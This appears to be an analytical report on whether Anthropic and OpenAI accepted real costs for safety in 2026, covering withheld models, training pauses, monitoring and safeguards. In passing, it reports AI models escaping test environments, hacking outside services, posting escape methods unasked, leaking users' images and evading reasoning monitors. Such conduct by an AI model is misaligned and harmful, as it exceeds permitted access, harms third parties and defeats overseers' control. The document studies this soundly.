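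The withdrawal supports the strong form of the suspicion only as a forecast. The person who led the rewrite expected that such a policy would not lead any company to make a significant unilateral pause, and Anthropic stopped promising one. Mowshowitz drew a similar conclusion about Anthropic but promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever made a long and costly pause. Anthropic no longer has a written rule that requires a pause, except in the two situations involving competitors. A later delay outside those situations, such as the November 2026 pretraining delay, is therefore better evidence of the company's own judgement than a pause under the old policy would have been.

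### Risk reports and outside review

Anthropic answers the charge that it has freed itself from constraint by saying that it must now explain itself more fully. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must state in the report whether the models have crossed the recommended thresholds, whether it meets the corresponding standards, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous.

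If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors) must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company must also describe what it knows about its rivals' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as inventing stronger security methods and using AI to search its development records for signs of sabotage. The goals are not binding, but the company says it will publicly grade its progress. Karnofsky thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews can still motivate staff to meet them. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly by making a goal official, and the threat to stop training mattered less.

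He also expects the reports to be more honest than assessments under the old policy, because staff no longer have to fear that an alarming conclusion will halt the company. That would help anyone trying to learn what Anthropic knows, but Anthropic could also report an unacceptable risk and continue anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke the same public reaction as a company breaking a promise to pause. Chris Painter of METR liked the new emphasis on transparency but worried about what TIME called a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm.

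Outside review could make the reports harder to ignore. A reviewer would see a version with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic would ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning and on what the company had withheld from the public. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they may criticise the company freely as long as they protect confidential information.

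At first, the policy required this review only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and left out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Karnofsky said that the company had little experience of such reviews and few suitable reviewers, and that an unfair review could do harm that Anthropic would struggle to answer without revealing secrets. Anthropic had already tried a partial review covering one of its four main risks, and was arranging a review of its first full report. He conceded that the requirement should ideally apply earlier, and attributed the later trigger partly to a lack of time.

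Anthropic tightened this part of the policy within weeks. Version 3.2, dated 29 April, lets the Trust demand a review of any Risk Report and requires Anthropic to get the Trust's approval before appointing a reviewer. Version 3.4 loosened the rules slightly. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the complete report, but now only at least 200 employees are guaranteed it, and other staff get a version with minimal redactions. These rules make it harder to hide a bad assessment, but neither a request from the Trust nor a critical review obliges the company to stop.

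### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework already allowed the company to adjust its own requirements for a category of risk if another developer built or released a system with High or Critical abilities in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does, that a rival's unprotected model raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI can reduce it alone.

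The clause has stricter conditions than Anthropic's old exception. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has already acted, whereas Anthropic could respond to a rival that was about to act. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support its claim that they are.

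If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet the last condition with very modest ones. The effective limit would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. The framework also leaves unclear whether the clause could lift the requirement to halt development of a Critical model. The clause refers to rivals' Critical systems, but it allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards", and the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards.

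OpenAI's written policy keeps more of the commitment to halt than Anthropic's does. OpenAI must still halt unless a competitor's conduct justifies changing that requirement, while Anthropic promises to delay only if its competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful. But competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use that exception, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when deciding whether a release has sufficient safeguards. The framework does not require a public announcement when that risk determines the decision.

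## Claude Mythos Preview is kept from general release, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Everyone else got access to a model of the same class on 9 June. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had never before publicly called one of its models too risky to release.

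### What the tests showed

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from real software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model found thousands of serious flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The developers have since patched the flaws described in the announcement, which confirms that at least those flaws were real.

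Earlier models could already find flaws, though. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, points out that Anthropic had credited Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, with finding more than 500. Mythos Preview improved more at turning flaws into working attacks. Opus 4.6 did this only twice in several hundred attempts on the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview did it 181 times, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In the version of this test described in Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

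The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial system. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. By May a newer version of Mythos had completed all the institute's simulations, according to the headline of The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

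This evidence was much firmer than the biological evidence of 2025, when Anthropic had to guess from written plans whether a beginner could make a weapon. A software attack, by contrast, can be checked by running it. In April 2026 the company knew that its model had the dangerous ability, but it did not know how much harm outside users would do with it, because many real networks are better defended than the simulations and the same ability helps defenders.

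The evidence on Mythos Preview's biological capabilities was still mixed. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" about whether the model passed the lower weapons threshold. Experts rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, a score the company treats as a meaningful sign of that level of ability. But biologists who used it to write a difficult virology protocol made 4.3 critical errors on average, and Anthropic had decided that only a result below 1.8 would be notable.

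Anthropic used classifiers against the uncertain biological risk and withheld the model because of the better-established cyber risk. The more costly response had stronger evidence behind it, as the weak form of the suspicion predicts. But Anthropic also trusted its biological classifiers and had nothing comparable for hacking, which could explain the difference just as well.

### A choice the policy did not require

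Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy in force had no threshold for cyberattacks, and in February Anthropic had removed its pledge to keep assessing them. Anthropic judged that the risks the policy did cover remained low. It withheld the model because wide access could help attackers as much as defenders, so compliance with a written rule can't explain the decision.

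The policy did require something much cheaper. When Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the company's last risk assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that the company missed the deadline. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, when many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If the post is right, Anthropic broke a rule that would have cost almost nothing to follow while voluntarily taking the expensive precaution of withholding the model from general release.

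### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the restricted programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders need to find and test flaws.

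Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free usage. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times what the company later charged for its general model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also gave $4 million to open-source security, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, many of them in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect over 100 million people.

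The programme gave these organisations a head start, but they could not make full use of it because partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could verify and patch them. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards.

### What withholding cost

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it gave up, but we can estimate it roughly. Nine weeks passed between the announcement and the general release of a comparable model. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of more than $47 billion a year by the end of that period, or about $8 billion over nine weeks. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone would have raised revenue by 10%, withholding it cost about $0.8 billion in sales. At 50%, the cost was about $4 billion. Both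 percentages are guesses, and several things reduced the net cost.

| Item | What is documented | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Lost general sales | Anthropic's total revenue | How much more customers would have bought |
| Credits and donations | Up to $100 million and $4 million | How much credit partners used, and what it cost Anthropic to serve them |
| Partner revenue | The price once credits ran out | The amount partners paid |
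| Scarce computing capacity | Limits on the comparable model in June | Any part in the April decision |
| Publicity | Heavy press coverage and a rising valuation | How much the company gained from withholding the model |
| Older models | Anthropic went on selling them and launched Opus 4.8 in May | How many customers would have switched to Mythos Preview |

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports a suspicion that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked the computing power to serve a popular new model. Anthropic said that its motive was purely safety. It did face a shortage in June, when it included the new public model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. Withholding Mythos Preview in April therefore probably cost Anthropic less revenue than demand alone suggests. But even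 with a shortage in April, Anthropic could have limited demand through pricing instead of withholding the model, by selling a limited amount to anyone willing to pay the partners' high price.

The publicity may have been worth more than the lost sales. In April, when Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public, Fortune put its value at around $380 billion and suggested that its unusual stance could pay off. By 11 June it was valued at $965 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If withholding Mythos Preview accounted for just 1% of that increase, it was worth nearly $6 billion to shareholders. Nobody can establish the true percentage, and a general release might have raised the valuation even more. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* credits part of the company's growth to Mythos, when hardly anyone could buy it.

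Withholding the model also protected it from imitators, who would have needed access to its outputs. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes how rivals, mostly in China, train cheaper models on the outputs of leading ones and then release their models for free.

Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of the model from 24 February, the day the company published the policy without the promise to pause. Anthropic had first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal systems. Some early versions behaved recklessly. One escaped from a test environment, as a tester had asked it to, and then posted details of the method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic still used the model widely for its own research and engineering, so it gave up sales but kept the model's help in building the next one, which it would have lost in a pause.

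Later results are weak evidence that the lost sales were at the lower end of the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and calls that poor growth by Anthropic's standards. There was no obvious boom after this class of model became generally available. The evidence is weak because a US government order interrupted sales three days after the launch and rivals had improved.

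Anthropic probably gave up between several hundred million and a few billion dollars in sales, and may have recovered all of it in other ways. The case refutes the claim that no company would ever hold back a finished model it could sell. It does not refute the stronger claim that companies adopt precautionary safeguards only when they are cheap, because the evidence of dangerous ability was firm and Anthropic was short of computing power.

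### The GPT-2 precedent

Sceptics had seen a similar decision in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce convincing fake news. OpenAI then released successively larger versions, ending with the complete model in November, after the expected harms had failed to appear. Researchers had disagreed about whether the caution was wise or a publicity stunt.

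The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the routine "scare, hype, release" and notes that some of the same people were behind it both times. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement.

The Decoder replies that the evidence is different this time, because OpenAI was predicting how people might misuse a model that wrote passable prose, while Anthropic had found flaws in widely used software that the software's makers could check. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had separately said that AI-generated security reports were obvious junk until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became serious. Simon Willison, a developer and blogger, thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted here.

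That is good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger. It doesn't settle Anthropic's motive, since a company can profit from a true warning. The reports Kroah-Hartman described also suggest that attackers could already get some of the same help from generally available models. If so, withholding Mythos Preview would have prevented less harm.

The two cases also differ in cost. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, which was a research model, so withholding it on ambiguous evidence was cheap, as the strong form of the suspicion predicts. Anthropic had much better evidence, but it was withholding a product that customers wanted.

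### What Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offered

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for vetted users.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | The same partners, with selected biologists to follow | Anyone |
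| Price per million tokens, input and output | $25 and $125, after credits | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |
| Hacking requests | Monitored | Allowed for cybersecurity partners | Sent to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry requests | Classifiers block dangerous ones | Allowed only for selected biologists | Mostly sent to Opus 4.8 |

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most people lost very little. Security professionals and biologists lost much more, because they paid for the most capable public model and often got answers from the previous one, even to harmless questions.

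In biology, Anthropic went well beyond its 2025 safeguards, which had blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It was "no longer certain" that this was enough, partly because its new models had outperformed specialised software in a test of predicting how a genetic change affects a virus used in gene therapy. The test did not establish that the models could help someone make a weapon, so Anthropic was again acting on ambiguous evidence. This time the precaution made its best public model much less useful to biologists, though they were a small part of its business.

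Anthropic also began keeping all business traffic on these models for 30 days, to catch attacks spread over many requests. Some companies refuse to let a supplier store their data. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the change "carries real costs for us with customers", and Mowshowitz lists the policy among the reasons for the slower growth. Anthropic has since made plans to run the monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own systems, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

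Two other restrictions also served Anthropic's commercial interests. One uses classifiers to detect attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. The other secretly made Fable 5 worse at helping people build advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that developers were furious and that Anthropic quickly agreed to tell users whenever this limit applied. The article still objects that the company was hindering people who might compete with it.

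### Whether a cheaper substitute ended the wait

Anthropic said in April that it would offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at the company, said the June release was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

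The tests partly supported that confidence. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and found none. In another test, Fable 5 refused every harmful one-off request about cyberattacks, even when testers added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, and Anthropic thought such jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out completely.

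Anthropic's statements in the two weeks before it released Fable 5 are hard to reconcile. On 28 May it reported "swift progress" on safeguards and promised a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. The next day, a week before the release, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

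The most likely explanation is that Anthropic lowered its standard for precision. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. At launch it said it had prioritized an early, safe release, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* quotes Penn calling the launch settings "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic could have built broad safeguards sooner than precise ones, and customers could tolerate them because Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. The planned share sale gave Anthropic another reason to hurry, but nothing published shows that it affected the date.

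By Anthropic's account, it stopped withholding the model because a cheaper safeguard had become available. A conscientious developer and a self-interested one would both release a model at that point, so the April decision says more about Anthropic's motives than the June one. In April Anthropic had no adequate safeguard for general use, and it kept the model back instead of selling it with monitoring alone. That is evidence of proportionate judgement. But self-interest could also explain the decision, because a cyberattack traced to Claude would have hurt Anthropic badly, particularly if it had struck Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which host its models.

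Nine weeks is too short to tell how long Anthropic would have kept giving up sales. If the safeguards had taken a year, rivals would have been selling comparable models by then, according to Anthropic's own forecast. Withholding Mythos Preview would then have cost the company more and protected fewer people.

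## OpenAI pauses training, August to October 2026

OpenAI slowed the training of its most capable models twice between July and October 2026. In August it held back work on Astra, an unreleased model, because test results were ambiguous and it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a security failure in which a model in training reached the outside internet.

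The August pause is hard to interpret because it followed a failure in July, when OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services.

### The order of events

OpenAI discovered the July attack on the 20th, about a week after it happened. It immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let them resume one by one under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates that pause to late July.

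The two-week pause had already begun when OpenAI concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out Critical. It based that conclusion on several days of tests and the opinions of experts, and announced it the next day. The Astra results can therefore hardly have caused the pause, although on 18 August OpenAI gave both the incident and those results as reasons for slowing down.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Most likely cause |
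|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From about 20 July, resuming one by one | July incident |
| RL training on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks from late July | July incident |
| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | From 7 August, resuming as each piece of work complied | Ambiguous test results |
| Its largest planned RL run, for later versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Both, plus a wish for more evidence that its models behave as intended |
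| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | September incident |

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first model to get that rating. By then it had restarted the large run, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. It released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, but ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) says that only some organisations got it at first.

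### How the doubt about Astra ended

OpenAI had already rated weaker models High in cybersecurity, so in August it only had to decide whether Astra had reached the next level. The decision took 25 days. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and built working attacks on both.

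OpenAI's published examples are impressive but few for a threshold that refers to "many" well-defended systems, so the finding still required judgement, and OpenAI leaned towards caution. Caution had also become less disruptive. The same finding on 7 August would have obliged the company to halt Astra's development, but by 1 September it had its new safeguards in place and had resumed the large run.

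OpenAI relied on several safeguards when it released Astra. It had trained the model to refuse more hacking requests, and Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced security abilities. OpenAI also ran tests based on the July incident, giving models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried it in none.

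OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives reasons to be cautious about that zero. In an update six days after the release, OpenAI wrote that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. It had more control over the reasoning it writes out before acting, which OpenAI's monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

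### Three possible causes

OpenAI's accounts of why it slowed down in August differ slightly. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks to harden its systems after the July incident, and Fortune (2026) gives the same account. But *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and that the incident had only made them more urgent.

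Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a third explanation. 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports him saying that no single event was decisive. He said researchers had seen various degrees of misalignment in several sets of results while abilities were growing faster than they expected, and that nobody should read the decision as a sign of imminent catastrophe. If this account is right, ambiguous evidence played a larger part than the dates suggest. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the slowdown as foresight, and the dates make the incident the more likely cause of the two-week pause.

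OpenAI followed the spirit of its framework's rule for Critical models, and part of its letter, but no clause forced it to hold back the largest run. Some reports implied a stronger obligation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, for example, says the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Forlini wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, but the company's statement that day said only that it "may" be, so the duty to halt did not yet apply. The measures OpenAI took on 7 August were roughly the extra protection that the framework asks for when the company merely expects a model to reach Critical. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that some of them went beyond the framework.

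The ambiguous results best explain why OpenAI stopped non-compliant work on Astra. They also best explain some of the delay to its release, since OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it tested protections. Axios also quotes a White House official who said that the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay. OpenAI never published the original release date, but the delay was probably shorter than 27 days. It would have been 27 days if OpenAI could have launched Astra on 7 August, which is unlikely because the model was still in testing.

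OpenAI probably would not have gone this far without the July incident. By early August it had stopped its riskiest runs and started to rebuild its research systems. Its staff told a security conference that week that they were "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Extending that effort to Astra was easier than starting from scratch. A company confident in its security might have responded to the same test results by adding some monitoring and carrying on.

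### Warnings before July

OpenAI had earlier warnings that it had not acted on, as one would expect if the incident changed what it stood to lose more than what it knew. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that the company saw hacking ability coming early in the year, started a programme in February to give defenders access, and had some of its best engineers design a more secure test environment. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not used its models to check whether its existing environments were secure. Brockman replied that weaker models would have achieved much less, but he conceded that "a couple of months ago could have also been the time".

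OpenAI also retested the case and concluded that the protections its public products had at the time would have prevented the July incident. Pachocki said the company already had tools that could detect what a model was trying to do, but had underestimated the system and not used them in that evaluation. Before July, OpenAI monitored only the internal work it considered riskiest.

High cost is a poor explanation for this lapse, because OpenAI had already built the protections and was paying to run them for its customers. There are good reasons to test a model without them, since such tests are often meant to find out everything the model can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that research settings differ from those its customers use, and that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. But those are also reasons to watch such a model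 more closely. This case, like xAI's missing filters in 2025, shows that a precaution can be affordable and still go unused until something goes wrong in public.

### The September pause

OpenAI reported the September incident on the 25th, five days after it happened. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for self-improving AI, wrote that "all inference" for its most capable models would remain stopped until the company had hardened its systems further. This pause was broader than the August one because OpenAI's own staff could not run the models either. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own systems again to look for other gaps.

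KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, says RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October. It dates the incident to 2 September, but 20 September fits OpenAI's statements and Kahn's reporting better.

OpenAI knew that its containment had failed, a month after it had announced measures to strengthen it, and Kahn concludes that those measures were insufficient. OpenAI had much less reason to think that the model had done serious harm, since the model's internet access was brief and limited. The research firm Transluce AI had also reported signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, but that report was unresolved.

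A developer that had judged the danger proportionately could well have paused at this point. The escape showed that OpenAI had overestimated its own security, so any risk estimate that relied on that security was too low. A short pause would also help it learn about other gaps. But by late September OpenAI also had a strong self-interested reason to pause. It had disclosed dozens of other unauthorised actions by its agents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and some of the agents had leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Altman had addressed the UN Security Council that week. Another serious escape while training continued would have been very hard to defend to regulators or customers.

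OpenAI barred its frontier models from the internet during training. It also had its strongest models look for ways out of their environments, and they found some. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, said they had still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

### What stopped and what stayed on sale

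Neither pause took a product away from customers. In August OpenAI continued its product work, other research and smaller training runs, and it mentioned no halt to pretraining in its statements that month. It could also keep selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident. It deactivated another model involved, which it had not named or released and whose value is unknown.

During the September pause, too, OpenAI was evidently still launching products while it kept its most capable models switched off internally. On 22 September, two days into the pause, it added information about two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra system card. A week later it added a section on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

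Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on 29 September that OpenAI had pulled the release of GPT-6.1 and would probably delay it. This is the clearest sign that the second pause affected a product launch. If so, the delay may have been short, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed.

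The August pause cost OpenAI money mostly by delaying later models. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect releases further off. The report also gives OpenAI's revenue for April to June as $6.7 billion, or about $0.5 billion a week. If the hold on the largest run lasted five weeks and both pauses together delayed later models by six and a half weeks, OpenAI's revenue over the length of that delay would be about $3.4 billion. If a new model raises revenue by 10%, the delay cost OpenAI roughly $0.3 billion in sales, and at 50% it cost about $1.7 billion. The 10% and 50% figures are the same guesses used for Mythos Preview, and they probably overstate OpenAI's losses, because it could make up some of the lost time and customers could buy Astra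 from September.

Idle hardware would have added less to the cost. Brockman said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs. Leaving 100,000 of them unused for two weeks would have wasted about $100 million, assuming each cost $3 an hour. OpenAI moved much of its computing power and many researchers to safety work, so it wasted less than that. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate leaves out the pause and the new safeguards.

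The demand on staff was heavier. Brockman said that OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing the company. That share can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 5–10% of all employees for ASL-3 security, because production engineers are only part of OpenAI's staff. But moving a quarter of any engineering group delays other work.

### The price of watching the models

OpenAI kept the monitoring after the pauses ended. Detectors inside the model check its internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning in more detail. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert is of the most serious kind and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to stop the run.

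The monitoring system adds roughly 20% more computing, but only to the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If that work were 30% of all OpenAI's inference (an invented share), total inference computing would rise by 6%.

OpenAI first required the monitoring for RL training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. From 7 August, it required monitoring for every internal use of Astra with tools. When it released Astra, it extended a similar system to customers' tool use, "with significant compute cost", according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Monitoring expenses, previously limited to research, therefore now rise with sales.

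Customers also bear some of the burden, because the monitor can interrupt their tasks. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may be able to review the action and continue, but for businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

Monitoring at this price is still cheap by the standard used for the earlier cases, because it does not delay training or release once it is running. It may get cheaper, as Anthropic's classifiers did, although OpenAI's system already has the kind of internal detector that made those classifiers cheap and still costs 20%. This is perhaps because checking a long series of actions takes more work than checking a single answer.

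### "A real competitive cost"

Altman and Brockman wrote of "a real competitive cost" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. The phrase suggests falling behind rivals, whereas the "great cost" OpenAI had mentioned in August came from meeting its new security standards.

Some evidence supports the claim. OpenAI was already behind when it slowed down. Yicai reported that Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion from April to June and that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion for the quarter. Time matters more to a company that is behind than to one with a comfortable lead. Brockman also told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

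But OpenAI has not shown that any rival gained a lead because of the pauses. It released Astra in early September and its next flagship 75 days later. Research inside the company also continued. Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the day Pachocki called for the whole industry to slow down, OpenAI reported that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human.

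### Whether a few weeks is a costly response

Many observers were unimpressed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, noted in the headline that OpenAI released the model "anyway", a month after pausing it. When Altman wrote in November that he was worried about the speed of progress, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggested that Altman himself could do something about it.

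The sceptics quoted by Yicai had a more serious objection, that outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had finished securing its systems. Some suspected the pause was marketing, and one wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders would have difficulty telling such a run from a real safety pause.

Later events weaken both suspicions but don't rule them out. Astra came out within weeks and performed very well, so OpenAI was not covering up a failure of that model, though Astra's performance is no evidence about the larger run OpenAI had held back. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to admit in September that its August repairs had left a gap. By October, METR and Redwood had examined OpenAI's systems and reported weaknesses, so there had been more outside scrutiny than was available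 to the sceptics in August.

Eleven days is about 15% of the 75 days between Astra and its successor. Five weeks is nearly half of that interval, and the five-week pause affected OpenAI's largest RL run. In such a fast-moving industry, the August slowdown was therefore a substantial sacrifice of time, even if the lost revenue was modest. It was still mild compared with the years-long pause that Anthropic's leaders had feared under their old policy.

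This case is still not a clear exception to the strong form of the suspicion. The July incident can explain the first two weeks and part of the hold on the largest run. The ambiguous results would then explain only the stop to some work on Astra and a delay to its release, whose length is unknown but certainly less than four weeks. Even that counts against the most literal form of the suspicion, that a developer would accept no delay at all on such evidence.

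OpenAI also didn't know in August how short the hold would be. Its executives gave no estimate of the delay, and Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment there, said the company was still far from back to normal. An open-ended hold is a larger commitment than a five-week one. But OpenAI had set the conditions for ending the hold and judged for itself when it had met them, so it could have limited the delay at any time.

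## Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict data, and later stages can't begin without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards rules he wants lawmakers to impose on the whole industry.

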